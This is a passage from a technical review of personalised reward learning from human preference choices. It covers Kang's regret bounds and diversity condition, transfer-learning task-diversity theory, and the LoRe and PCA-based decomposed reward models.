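The four tides users pass this test for the true candidate, even though three of them have similar weights. The eigenvalues of their G are about 3.9, 2.4 and 0.06. The direction with the smallest eigenvalue lies almost entirely along the detail component, which determines the choice between A, B and D for them.

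"Diversity" is slightly misleading here. If the representation has one component and all users give it a weight of 2, G is 4 and has full rank, though the users agree about everything. With ten components, full rank requires at least ten users whose weights are linearly independent, but their best responses can still be the same. The test is also stricter than necessary, because it covers directions that never change a best response. For example, it requires some user to give nonzero weight to a component even if that component has the same value for every answer to a given prompt.

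### How strong the results are

If C1, C2 and the diversity condition hold, the expected total regret of the greedy learner is at most

Δmax × (1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(e^c − 1))

for any number of rounds. Δmax is the largest possible loss from a single wrong response. N is the number of candidates needed to cover the class to a certain tolerance, and c is a positive constant that measures how quickly the choices expose costly mistakes.

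The offline version uses a fixed record of n choices, with all responses sampled from π0. The expected regret of the fitted reward is at most 2 Δmax N e^(−cn), with a larger c than in the online case. To guarantee a regret of ε, the learner needs a number of choices proportional to log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in regret takes the same number of extra choices. Kang also shows that no offline learner can improve on this logarithmic rate in general. Nonzero regret can't be arbitrarily small, so the probability of any regret also falls exponentially with n.

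Earlier guarantees were weaker because they measured something harder.

| Result | Rewards | What regret compares | Total regret after T rounds | Offline choices for regret ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | one for everybody | whole sampled policies | order log T | order 1/ε |
| Kang, earlier paper | one for everybody | top responses | bounded | order log(1/ε) |
| Kang, personalised paper | one per user | top responses | bounded | order log(1/ε) |

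When regret compares whole policies, every error in the fitted reward adds to it. The squared error typically falls in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T grows like log T. Errors smaller than half the margin add nothing if regret compares only top responses, so the sum can stop growing.

The earlier paper needed only C1 and C2, as does the offline theorem for personalised rewards. The online personalised theorem is the only one of Kang's upper bounds that requires diversity. Kang proves that total regret must grow at least as fast as log T when the diversity condition fails, though it is questionable whether the condition can fail while C1 and C2 hold.

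The bounds are finite but can be very large. Let γ₀ be the smallest amount by which a candidate that would cause regret raises the average prediction loss on responses sampled from π0. With pairs of responses, η = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the online formula allows about 4.7 million rounds with regret if γ₀ is 1, even if a single candidate could cover the whole class. With a more realistic γ₀ of 0.01, it allows 47 billion. The offline constant is much better, but at γ₀ = 0.01 each tenfold reduction in the bound still takes about 21 million more choices. These are worst-case guarantees, and real learners may do far better, but the theorem gives no practical estimate of when regret will stop.

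The theorem also does not cover someone who joins later. The class includes weights for a fixed list of users, and the result depends on each of them continuing to arrive.

### Why costly rounds die out

The proof has four parts, most of which Kang adapted from the earlier paper by replacing each prompt with a user-prompt pair.

**Regret is either zero or at least a fixed amount.** If every estimated reward is less than Δ/2 from the true one, the best response stays the best. Two candidates this close to each other therefore have the same best responses for every user and prompt. By C1, only finitely many candidates can all be at least Δ/2 apart, so the class contains only finitely many assignments of best responses to users and prompts. Any two of these assignments differ in at least some minimum share of rounds, and each wrong response adds at least Δ to the regret. A candidate's average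 regret is therefore either zero or at least Δ times that share. On the tides prompt, with a minimum margin of 0.02 and four equally common users, any nonzero average regret is at least 0.02 × 1/4 = 0.005.

**High-regret candidates predict choices worse.** A mistaken candidate's expected excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the ones it predicts. Kang shows that this divergence is at least a fixed multiple of the mean squared error in rewards. When a high-regret candidate has nearly the right weights, the diversity condition keeps the mean squared error away from zero.

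Kang uses compactness for high-regret candidates whose weights are far from the true weights for at least one user. If their excess losses could get arbitrarily close to zero, the class would have to contain a high-regret candidate with zero excess loss. But that candidate would predict every choice perfectly, so its centred rewards would equal the true ones and it would have no regret. Together, the two cases give the positive minimum γ₀.

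The minimum can be small. In the tides example, the candidate with the wrong interest value for D has an excess loss of only about 0.0005 per choice. On average, the learner would need nearly 6,000 choices before the data favoured the true candidate by 20 to 1, and until then the learner could easily give U1 the wrong answer.

**The learner keeps sampling every response.** The excess loss above is an average over responses drawn from π0, but the online learner draws from its own policy. To convert between the two, Kang uses the bounded ratio that Wu and colleagues identified. With rewards between −B and B, the learner's policy gives each response at least e^(−2ηB) times its probability under π0. A set of K responses is therefore at least e^(−2KηB) times as likely as under π0, so the excess loss under the learner's policy is at least that fraction of the excess loss under π0. For two responses,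 with η = 1 and B = 1, the fraction is 0.018. This step accounts for most of the gap between the online and offline constants, because offline data already come from π0 and need no conversion.

**Misleading records become exponentially rare.** The refit always picks a candidate that explains the record at least as well as the true one. A high-regret candidate is expected to fit worse than the true one in every round, so the learner can pick it only if it fits the whole record at least as well by chance. A standard inequality for sums of bounded random quantities shows that the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Applying the inequality to the N candidates that cover the class, and allowing for the gaps between them, gives a probability of at most 2Ne^(−ct) that the learner picks a high-regret candidate after t rounds. These probabilities have a finite sum over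 all future rounds. Because of the minimum regret in the first part of the proof, only rounds with a high-regret candidate have any regret, apart from the first round, when the learner has no data.

### The simulation

Kang first tested the idea on a single reward shared by everyone, with six possible responses compared in pairs. Over 50 runs of 200 rounds, total regret levelled off after roughly 100 rounds. With offline data, an exponential curve fitted the fall in regret better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.875 against 0.656, on a log scale).

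The personalised simulation has 10 users and 10 reward components. Each user has 100 prompts and 100 possible responses, and each prompt or response is a list of five random numbers instead of text. The smallest margin is 1.0 and the median is 2.2, so users pick their favourite over the runner-up at least 73% of the time, and typically about 90%. Their choices are far more decisive than those in the tides example. In each round, the learner samples one response from its own policy and one from the uniform reference policy. Kang ran the simulation once for each of three values of η, with 400,000 rounds per run.

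| η | Total regret after 200,000 rounds | Total regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Nearly all the regret comes early, as the theorem predicts. If the totals were proportional to log T, they would have risen by about 6% in the second half of the run, but the largest rise was 0.7%. With η = 1, however, occasional mistakes continued until near the end. That run added 272 units of regret in the second half, and each mistake adds at least 1.0, so there were up to about 270 wrong responses. Kang's plot omits these because it stops at 200,000 rounds. A slow logarithmic rise on top of a large early total would look much the same, and one run per setting is not enough to tell how much the results vary by chance.

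A more serious limitation is that this simulation can't show what user diversity contributes. Each user's reward depends on a 5-by-5 matrix, which the model builds as a weighted sum of ten shared matrices. Ten shared matrices are enough to reproduce any ten users exactly, since each could be one user's own matrix. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the learner is therefore fitting ten unrelated reward models, and what it learns about one user doesn't constrain the others. The earlier theorem, which has no diversity condition, would apply to each user separately.

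Kang also ran an offline test with 10, 50 and 100 users and up to 100,000 choices, still with ten components. Average regret fell roughly exponentially for all three group sizes, including 50 and 100 users, where the shared representation does restrict the model. This supports the offline theorem, which doesn't require user diversity.

### The diversity diagnostic

To check that the simulated users were diverse enough, Kang computed the trace tr(ΣH), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the true user weights. H is calculated from the 100 user–prompt pairs with the smallest margins, which are 10% of all pairs. For each pair, Kang took the difference between the representations of the best and second-best responses and multiplied it by its own transpose. H is the average of the resulting matrices.

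The diagnostic is the variance across users of the difference between their rewards for the two responses, averaged over close decisions. In the online simulation it is 17.46, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 4 reward units. Kang treats this as confirmation that the diversity condition holds.

A positive trace does not establish that. The trace adds up variation over all directions, so it can be positive even when users do not vary in one of them. Suppose half of the close decisions depend only on formality and half only on concision. If users' formality weights have a variance of 4 and their concision weights are identical, the diagnostic is 2, even though users do not vary in the component that decides half the cases. Kang's own simulation must also have a direction without variation, because it has ten components and the covariance matrix of ten users has a rank of at most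 nine.

In the offline test, the trace gives little information about the weakest direction. As the number of users increases from 10 to 100, the smallest eigenvalue of G rises nearly 190-fold, from 0.12 to 22.8, while the diagnostic rises only from 0.70 to 1.55.

Centring causes a different error because the covariance matrix Σ subtracts the average user's weights, whereas G does not. If everyone gives concision a weight of 1, its variance is zero, but their choices still reveal errors in how the learner measures concision. If concision were the only component, these users would score zero on the diagnostic but pass the full-rank test. Since G equals Σ plus a positive semidefinite matrix, centring can only understate the diversity that the theorem needs. The trace is the more worrying problem because it can make a population look diverse enough when it isn't.

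The smallest eigenvalue of G, which Kang also reports, is a better check. It is 3.05 in the online simulation, so the true weights have full rank. But Lemma 4.3 requires full rank for every candidate the learner might consider, and one eigenvalue for the true weights can't establish that.

Kang did not run a low-diversity simulation for comparison. A useful test would have many more users than components and would vary how well the users' weights cover the representation, while keeping the margins and the number of choices fixed. Without such a comparison, the flat regret curves do not show whether diversity is essential or makes no difference.

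## Is user diversity necessary? Testing the lower bound

Kang calls decision-relevant diversity both necessary and sufficient for bounded regret. The argument for necessity is the log T lower bound in Theorem 4.5. The steps of its proof are sound, but results in the paper's appendix imply that the diversity condition always holds when C1 and C2 do, so the theorem never applies. Diversity still affects how fast a system learns about its users, and it matters much more for people who join after training.

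### The claimed lower bound

Theorem 4.5 assumes C1 and C2 and supposes that the diversity condition fails. Then for any admissible learner and any large enough T, the class contains a possible truth under which the learner's expected total regret is at least

(Δ ε₀ / 8Δmax) × log T.

As before, Δ is the minimum margin, ε₀ is the smallest positive average regret, and Δmax is the largest loss from one wrong response. A learner is admissible if its probability of sampling each response is between 1/β and β times that response's probability under π0, where β = e^(2ηB). The greedy learner is admissible, but a learner that stops showing some responses is not.

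The proof uses two possible truths, p and q, that have different best responses but lead users to make nearly the same choices. If the condition fails, the class contains such pairs with an arbitrarily small average squared difference in rewards, while their best responses still differ in at least a fixed share s of rounds. The argument has four steps.

1. Each round provides little evidence about which truth is right. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two possible histories grows by at most κ/2 per round, where κ is Kβ times the average squared difference in rewards.
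2. The learner therefore behaves almost the same way under both truths. By round t, the probability of any particular behaviour differs between them by at most ½√((t−1)κ).
3. When p and q disagree about the best response, whatever the learner picks is wrong under at least one of them. The two expected regrets in round t therefore add up to at least Δ(s − ½√((t−1)κ)).
4. For a given T, Kang picks a pair with κ ≤ s²/log T. The difference in step 2 then stays below s/2 for the first log T rounds, so regret under one of the truths is at least proportional to log T.

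For a million rounds, log T is about 13.8, so the proof counts mistakes only in the first 13 rounds, but it doesn't have to stop there. Since κ can be arbitrarily small, a pair with κ ≤ s²/T would work just as well, and the learner could not tell the two truths apart for all T rounds. The same argument would then give worst-case regret proportional to T, which is far worse than log T.

The pair also changes with T, so even if the condition could fail, the theorem would describe the worst case in the class at each horizon without identifying a single population whose regret grows forever.

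### Why the condition cannot fail

Kang's offline theorem contradicts Theorem 4.5 unless C1 and C2 guarantee diversity. Consider a learner that always samples from π0, refits after each choice and recommends the top response under its latest fit. It is admissible because it samples every response with exactly its probability under π0. The offline theorem covers data collected this way, so the learner's expected regret in round t is at most 2ΔmaxNe^(−ct). These bounds have a finite sum over all rounds, so its total expected regret is bounded. The offline theorem requires only C1 and C2, so this holds whether or not users are diverse. But by Theorem 4.5, no admissible learner can have bounded regret when diversity fails.

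The appendix contains the proof in two pieces. Lemma F.1 starts from C1 and C2 and derives a loss gap: every candidate with regret of at least ε₀ predicts choices worse than the truth does, by at least some positive amount γ. Kang introduces the lemma for the offline theorem and notes that it needs no diversity assumption. Theorem E.14 then proves that the diversity condition at regret level ε₀ is equivalent to the existence of such a gap. Since the gap always exists, so does the diversity. The inequalities behind the theorem even give a figure for the modulus,

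d(r) ≥ γ/K − M²r²,

where M is the greatest length of any centred representation in the class. For small r, the right-hand side is positive.

The full-rank test in Lemma 4.3 is unnecessary for the same reason. The lemma's proof assumes that the modulus shrinks to zero, uses full rank to show that the representation errors shrink, and concludes from this that the reward errors shrink. But the modulus already measures squared reward errors, apart from a term that vanishes with r, so the proof works for any population without the full-rank step.

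Errors that are completely invisible to every user are harmless because they change nobody's rewards. The remaining worry is that harmful errors could be arbitrarily hard to see, but a short calculation rules this out when there are finitely many responses.

Suppose a mistaken candidate ranks y′ highest for some user and prompt when y is best. C2 applies to both the true rewards and the candidate's, so y truly leads by at least Δ, while under the candidate y′ leads by at least Δ. The candidate is therefore wrong about the gap between the two responses by at least 2Δ. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when the candidate is wrong by Δ on each response, in opposite directions. If π0 gives every response a probability of at least m, the mean squared error in this user's rewards is then at least 2mΔ². Two candidates that disagree do so in at least a share s of rounds, so the overall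 average is at least 2smΔ².

On the tides prompt, with four equally likely answers, four equally common users and a minimum margin of 0.02, this lower limit is 0.00005. That is small, but no harmful error can be smaller. The formula depends on how often users and responses appear and how large the margins are, but not on how the users' weights differ.

If C1 and C2 hold, a system with a single user therefore satisfies Kang's diversity condition, as does a system with a thousand users who have identical weights. Despite its name, the condition does not restrict the user population under these assumptions.

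### What the users' weights still change

The loss gap is always positive, but its size depends on the users and determines how long learning takes. In the tides example, the learner needs nearly 6,000 choices to rule out the wrong interest value for answer D at odds of 20 to 1.

Suppose U2, U3 and U4 had no interest in astronomy, so their interest weights were zero. Since all four answers have the same true interest value, nobody's best answer or choice probabilities would change, and the same error would still mislead U1. But only U1's choices would provide evidence of the error, so the learner would need about 18,000 choices in total. If this candidate were the hardest in the class to detect, Kang's limit on the number of costly rounds would grow roughly tenfold, because it depends on the square of the gap.

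Other users help here because they care about the same component, and they don't have to differ from one another. If all four users had an interest weight of 2, the evidence would build up slightly faster than it does with the original, more varied weights. Kang's simulations don't compare populations that cover the representation well with populations that cover it badly, but such a comparison could measure this effect. For users in the training data, the early phase of mistakes should differ in length between the two populations, and regret should level off in both.

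### How the guarantee can break

For the condition to fail, C1 or C2 has to go. In both cases the trouble comes from somewhere other than the users.

Without compactness, a serious error can go undetected because it concerns a response that π0 almost never produces. Suppose there is one reward component and every user gives it a weight of 1. π0 produces answer A half the time, Z₁ a quarter of the time, Z₂ an eighth of the time, and so on without end. In one candidate reward function, A has a reward of 1 and every Z has a reward of 0. In each of the others, a single Z answer has a reward of 2 instead and is best for every user. C2 holds because the margin is at least 1 in every case, but C1 fails because the class contains infinitely many candidates, any two of which differ by 2 on some response.

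If Z₂₀ is the good answer, a learner that samples pairs from π0 sees it about once in a million rounds. Until then, the choices look the same as if A were best, and each recommendation of A adds 1 to the regret. For any number of rounds T, some Z is so rare that the learner will probably not see it, so worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. Kang's modulus is zero here and the diversity condition fails, even though G equals 1 and has full rank. More varied users would not help, because users' choices provide no information about an answer they are never shown.

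A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so this example cannot occur exactly, but the finite version is still a serious problem. If each token of a 100-token answer has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the full answer has a probability of around 10⁻⁵². With m that small, the lower bound of 2smΔ² is positive but too small to be useful. In practice, learners rely on similar answers having similar representations, so that a common answer can provide evidence about a rare one. This does not help with an excellent response unlike anything π0 usually produces.

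Without the uniform margin, C1 alone still ensures that the choices can expose any mistake above a fixed size, but mistakes no longer have a minimum size, so ever smaller ones can persist. Suppose there is one user, one prompt and two answers, and the first answer leads the second by an unknown amount that may be positive or negative. After t comparisons, the learner's estimate of the lead has a standard error of about 2/√t. If the true lead is 0.1, it takes 400 comparisons to bring the standard error down to 0.1, and mistakes during that time add at most 40 to the regret. If the true lead is 0.01, the same precision relative to the lead takes 40,000 comparisons, and mistakes can add up to 400. Over T rounds, the worst case is a lead of about 1/√T, with total regret proportional to √T.

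With many prompts, the small margins usually differ in size. Suppose they vary smoothly down to zero. By round t, the learner makes mistakes mainly on prompts with margins below about 1/√t. These prompts make up roughly 1/√t of the total, and each mistake adds at most about 1/√t to the regret, so the expected regret in that round is about 1/t. The total expected regret over T rounds therefore grows like log T.

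Logarithmic regret may therefore describe real systems fairly well, whose fitted models do not satisfy C2. But this regret comes from near-ties between responses and would appear even if the users' weights pointed in every possible direction.

### Someone who joins later

The analysis so far covers a fixed list of users who keep making choices. The conclusions change when a system learns its representation from one group and then uses it for someone outside that group.

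Suppose there are two training users, with weights (1, 0) and (2, 0), so neither cares about the second component. The true representations of two answers are φ(A) = (0.6, 0) and φ(B) = (0.5, 0.3). The system learns A's representation correctly but records B's as (0.5, −0.2). A new user then arrives with weights (1, 1).

| User | Weights | True reward of A | True reward of B | Learned reward of A | Learned reward of B |
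|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training user | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second training user | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| New user | (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

G has 2.5 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so this population fails the full-rank test. The training users lose nothing, and no amount of data from them would reveal the error. But because of this failure, the new user gets A instead of B and loses 0.2 each time, even though the system has the right weights for them.

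The harm depends on the new user's weights. Someone with weights of (3, 0) would not be harmed. If a new user's weights are a linear combination of the training users' weights, an error that is invisible to every training user is also invisible to the new user. If the training users' weights span the whole space, this holds for any new user.

Training users are of little use if their weights only barely span the space. For example, weights of (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) span both dimensions, but a new user's weights of (0, 1) equal 100 times the difference between them. Errors of 0.001 in the two training users' rewards, in opposite directions, therefore become an error of 0.2 for the new user. A very small minimum eigenvalue of G is a sign of this problem, and here it is 0.000025.

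A system normally has to estimate a new user's weights from a few of their choices, and this can sometimes compensate for a bad representation. If the new user compared only A and B, weights of (0, −1) on the learned representation would reproduce B's true lead of 0.2, and the system would pick B. But the same weights apply to every prompt. If the learned representation is right on the other prompts, the system will estimate weights of (1, 1) from the user's choices there and still pick A for this one.

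The system could correct the mistake by refitting the representation as well. The new user picks B over A 55% of the time, whereas the learned representation with the right weights predicts 43%. About 100 comparisons of these two answers would favour the true representation by 20 to 1. By then the new user has in effect joined the training group, so Kang's theorem for existing users applies to them too. The loss is permanent only if the system keeps the representation fixed.

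### Task diversity in transfer learning

Keeping the representation fixed is standard in transfer learning, where a system learns features from several tasks and reuses them on a new one with little data. The field's task-diversity assumptions are mathematically almost the same as Kang's full-rank test, but they are meant to ensure that the learned features work on the new task, whereas Kang's theorem is about the tasks already in the training data.

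*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) gives the most general version. A learner has n samples from each of t training tasks, each of which applies its own simple function to a shared representation. The learner fits the representation and the functions together, then freezes the representation and fits a new function from m samples of the new task. For personalised rewards, each user is a task and the function is the user's weights.

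Their definition of diversity compares two ways of measuring how bad a learned representation is. The first is the extra prediction loss it causes on the training tasks, on average. The second is the extra loss on the worst new task from some specified set. Both allow the best possible refitting of the task's own function, so an error counts only if no change of weights can repair it. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every representation the learner might choose,

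worst new-task loss ≤ (average training loss)/ν + ε.

A representation that works well for the training users must then also work for new ones. In the example with A and B, the average training loss is zero. If refitting the weights cannot eliminate the error across all prompts, the new user's loss is positive, and no value of ν satisfies the inequality when ε = 0.

When the tasks are diverse, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the extra loss on the new task is at most of the order of

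(1/ν) √((C_rep + t·C_task)/(nt)) + √(C_task/m) + ε,

leaving out logarithmic factors. C_rep and C_task measure how complex the representation and the task-specific functions are. The first term shrinks as the training tasks provide more data. What remains depends on the complexity of the new user's weights, so the new user doesn't have to supply enough data to learn the representation.

One of their applications, logistic regression, directly fits Bradley–Terry choices. It uses d raw features, which a linear representation compresses to r components. If the raw features are the differences between two responses, this is a personalised reward model with a linear representation. The diversity condition then requires the average of λ_uλ_uᵀ over the training users to have a positive smallest eigenvalue. This average is Kang's G when users are equally common. With plenty of training data, the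 new user's extra loss falls as √(r/m) instead of √(d/m). For 1,000 raw features and ten components, the same accuracy takes about a hundredth as many choices.

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies numerical prediction with squared error. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of G to be within a constant factor of the average eigenvalue, not just positive. With k components and weights of length about 1, the eigenvalues add up to about 1, so the average is about 1/k. The requirement means that the training tasks cover all directions about equally well. The expected extra error on a new task is then of order dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂, up to logarithms and the noise level, where T is the number of training tasks (not rounds), n₁ is the number of samples from each, and n₂ is the number from the new task. Learning the new task alone would give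 d/n₂. The result averages over new tasks whose weights do not favour any direction much. For one particular new task, the bound can be up to k times larger.

The diversity assumption also determines whether more data from each user helps. Earlier theory assumed only that the tasks were independent draws from some distribution. Du and colleagues explain that the bound on a new task's error then shrinks like 1/√T, however many samples each training task has, and that in some cases no better rate is possible. A new user may want something that no earlier user wanted. If the training users cover every direction, all n₁T samples count towards learning the representation.

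Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, bring the spanning assumption into personalised alignment. They fit a shared representation and each user's weights together, and assume that the weights span the whole space, so that the pooled choices contain information about every dimension. For a new user, they freeze the representation and estimate only that user's weights. They also use the assumption to improve the sample complexity of learning rewards, which fits its remaining role for existing users, where it affects how much data the system needs.

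These guarantees are hard to apply to current preference data. The linear theorems of both Tripuraneni and Du require each training task to have more samples than raw features. A language model's internal description of a response often has thousands of entries, while the median participant in PRISM or Community Alignment made fewer than 100 comparisons. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so low-rank reward models may still work with far fewer comparisons, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

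A new user's prompts also have to match those of earlier users. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs. For linear representations, Du and colleagues require only that the training inputs vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a new user could satisfy the condition on weights and still ask about something no earlier user had raised.

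The transfer theorems bound average prediction error, not regret. A small average error can still change the best response when the margin is narrow or when the best response is rare under π0. A representation that transfers well by this measure can therefore give a new user the wrong answer on some prompts.

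## Finding the components: LoRe and decomposed reward models

The transfer theorems cover when a learned representation works for a new user, but not how to find a small set of components. Developers usually start from an existing reward model and take its embedding of a prompt and response, a list of several thousand numbers that the model computes just before its final score. A component is then a direction in this embedding, and a developer has to choose a few from thousands of possible directions, none of them named.

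### Learning components and weights together

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapt an idea from recommender systems. A film service can put its ratings in a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, then fill the gaps by assuming that every row is a mix of a few underlying rows. Language models can produce far too many responses for such a table, so LoRe replaces its columns with a function of the embedding e(x,y):

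R_u(x,y) = λ_u · Vᵀe(x,y).

The embedding has 4,096 numbers and comes from a reward model that LoRe leaves unchanged. The shared basis V has 4,096 rows and K columns, and each column is one component. The user weights λ_u must be non-negative and sum to one, so a user's reward is a weighted average of K component scores. Multiplying V by the weights gives the user's reward direction, Vλ_u, a list of 4,096 numbers that is enough to score any response for that user.

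LoRe fits V and all the weights to the training users' choices by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. It averages the loss within each user first, so that people who made many comparisons don't dominate. The released code alternates between adjusting V with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights with V fixed. Each step is a convex problem, so it has no false minima, but the joint problem is not convex. For a new user, LoRe keeps V fixed and fits only the K weights. Bose and colleagues choose K between 2 and 50 by testing on held-out data.

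With ten components and 1,000 users, this model has about 51,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 2.4 million for variational preference learning (VPL), an earlier method that uses a neural network to summarise each user's choices.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM. PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each. Ten existing reward models scored the responses, and each simulated user is a random mix of those models. TL;DR contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and 40 of its annotators made enough choices to use. The table gives held-out pairwise accuracy, averaged over users in the training data and new users, along with results from a later replication by Lee and colleagues.

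| Dataset | Shared reward (Bose) | LoRe (Bose) | Shared reward (Lee) | LoRe (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| PersonalLLM, "near uniform" users | 93.2% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 92.6% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user | 63.7% | 66.5% | 60.9% | 61.7% |
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

The most surprising result is on PRISM, where LoRe raised accuracy for new users from 61% to 71% with fewer than four comparisons from each. However, the original figures are unreliable because the released preprocessing had a fault, which Eldagla and colleagues later described. In Lee and colleagues' replication, LoRe does worse than a single shared reward on PersonalLLM, about equally well on PRISM and slightly better on TL;DR. Lee and colleagues used a much smaller language model and retrained all of it, so the replication does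 not directly test the original figures, but its results give little reason to expect large gains.

Two features of PersonalLLM also make it a weak test of whether a system can find a user's best response. First, each comparison pairs the response a simulated user likes most with the one they like least. A reward model can rank every such pair correctly and still rank the second-best response above the best. Second, the "near uniform" users weight the ten reward models unevenly. If all ten weights were equal, the sum of their squares would be 0.1. For these users the expected sum is 0.55, so one or two reward models usually dominate. For the "very diverse" users it is 0.99, so almost every user's preferences match those of a single reward model.

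### Why a single column has no fixed meaning

The fit doesn't support reading each column of V as a taste and each weight as how strongly a user has that taste. Eldagla and colleagues point out that if the weights can have either sign, one can replace V by VR and every user's weights λ_u by R⁻¹λ_u, where R is any invertible K × K matrix, without changing any prediction. The two changes cancel in the product Vλ_u.

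In the earlier example with formal, short and casual responses, the two users disagree about the first component, formality, and agree about the second, concision. Replacing these components with "concision plus formality" and "concision minus formality" shows what can go wrong.

| | Formality | Concision | Concision plus formality | Concision minus formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who prefers formal responses | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
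| User who prefers casual responses | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The rewards are unchanged. For instance, the formal response scores 1 on the first new component and −1 on the second, so the first user's reward for it is still 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. But in the new description the users disagree about both components, so whether "the second component" matters for personalisation depends on an arbitrary choice of description. As Eldagla and colleagues note, a suitable R can give a column any desired similarity to a named concept such as helpfulness. Only the reward directions Vλ_u and the space they span stay the same, so it makes sense to call only these decision-relevant.

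LoRe's restriction on the weights removes only some of this freedom. Suppose one component adds 5 points per unit of formality and the other subtracts 5. A user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gains 1 point per unit. Components of plus and minus 10 with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give the same reward. With two or more components, one can always move the columns further apart and make the weights more even without changing any reward, so the restriction alone doesn't determine the columns. This is true even for users who put all their weight on a single component, as most of the very diverse users in PersonalLLM nearly do. A user with weights of 1 and 0 on the original components gains 5 points per unit, and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the components of plus and minus 10 give the same reward.

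LoRe's restriction on weights lowers its accuracy when there are few components. With one component, every user's weight is 1, so everyone has the same reward and the model cannot represent opposite tastes. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users with deliberately conflicting tastes. With one component, LoRe got 50.9% of held-out pairs right, about the same as guessing, whereas a model that allowed negative weights got 89.0%. Adding a second component raised LoRe's accuracy to 88.8%, because one component could represent a taste and the other its opposite.

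Restricting the weights to be non-negative requires only one extra component in principle, so ten signed components become eleven, not twenty. Any bounded group of points on a line fits between two end points, one on a plane fits inside a triangle, and one in K dimensions fits inside a shape with K + 1 corners. If the columns of V are the corners, non-negative weights that sum to one can reach every user, although the fitting procedure still has to find suitable corners.

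### Components from the variation between responses

LoRe requires data that records who made each choice. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for components in pooled data with no record of individual users. They call the result decomposed reward models.

1. For each recorded choice, compute the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses.
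2. Subtract the second from the first, giving a difference z = e(x,y⁺) − e(x,y⁻).
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to all the differences. PCA finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.
4. Use each direction as a reward function, or head, that scores a response by multiplying its embedding by that direction.

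The method needs no training beyond the PCA. An embedding of 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 heads, and Luo and colleagues keep the first 100. They use about 550,000 comparisons from several public collections, some labelled by people and some by GPT models.

The argument for PCA is weaker than the results. Luo and colleagues try to connect it to the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that the differences average to zero and approximating the loss for small reward gaps. Their approximation contains a constant c whose value they don't give. It is −1/4, and with a negative c their equation has no solution except a reward of zero. The approximate log-probability of a choice with reward gap t is

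log σ(t) ≈ −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8.

If the differences average to zero, so does the middle term. Among directions of a fixed length, the one with the smallest average t² then fits best, and this is the direction with the least variance. To this order of approximation, the last principal component therefore fits better than the first.

PCA also makes almost no use of what people chose. It depends on the products zzᵀ, which are the same for z and −z, so it would return the same components if everyone had made the opposite choice in every comparison. The choices can affect the components only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts before it measures variation. Subtracting this average reduces the measured variation in qualities that people consistently prefer. If the chosen response were always exactly 1 unit more accurate than the rejected one, accuracy would have no variance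 and PCA would rank it last.

### What the leading heads correspond to

Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 heads on two benchmarks they had not used for the PCA. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and the Reasonable Preference Reversal test (RPR) has categories such as humour and scientific rigour. With embeddings from a reward model based on Gemma-2B, the first head had the highest overall accuracy on both benchmarks, though other heads did best in particular categories. On RewardBench, the first head scored 73.5%, compared with 73.3% for a single head trained on all the choices.

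| Category | Trained single head | Best of 100 PCA heads | Position of that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat comparisons | 46.7% | 66.0% | 4th |
| Reasoning | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33rd |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 10th and 27th (tied) |
| Narrative | 66.2% | 82.5% | 13th |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 10th |

Sun and van der Schaar interpret the first head as the majority preference and the others as particular aspects of quality. Their interpretation of the first head is plausible, but it may hold because the embeddings come from a model already trained to predict preferences. The largest variation in that model's last layer probably follows what the model rewards.

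The labels for the other heads need more caution. Luo and colleagues found the best head for each category by trying all 100 on the test data, and did not examine the heads by hand. Some categories have only a little over 80 comparisons. If 100 unrelated heads all guessed at random, the best would get about 64% right. Chance can't explain 96% on humour, but it makes small differences between heads hard to interpret. The tenth head is also joint best for user-friendliness and best for humour, so it doesn't correspond neatly to either. With embeddings from a larger Llama model, the best heads for humour are the 8th and 38th, so the numbering doesn't carry over from one model to another.

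### Fitting a new user by weighting the heads

To adapt to a new user, Luo and colleagues measure each head's average loss L_i on a few of the user's choices, then set its weight to

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j).

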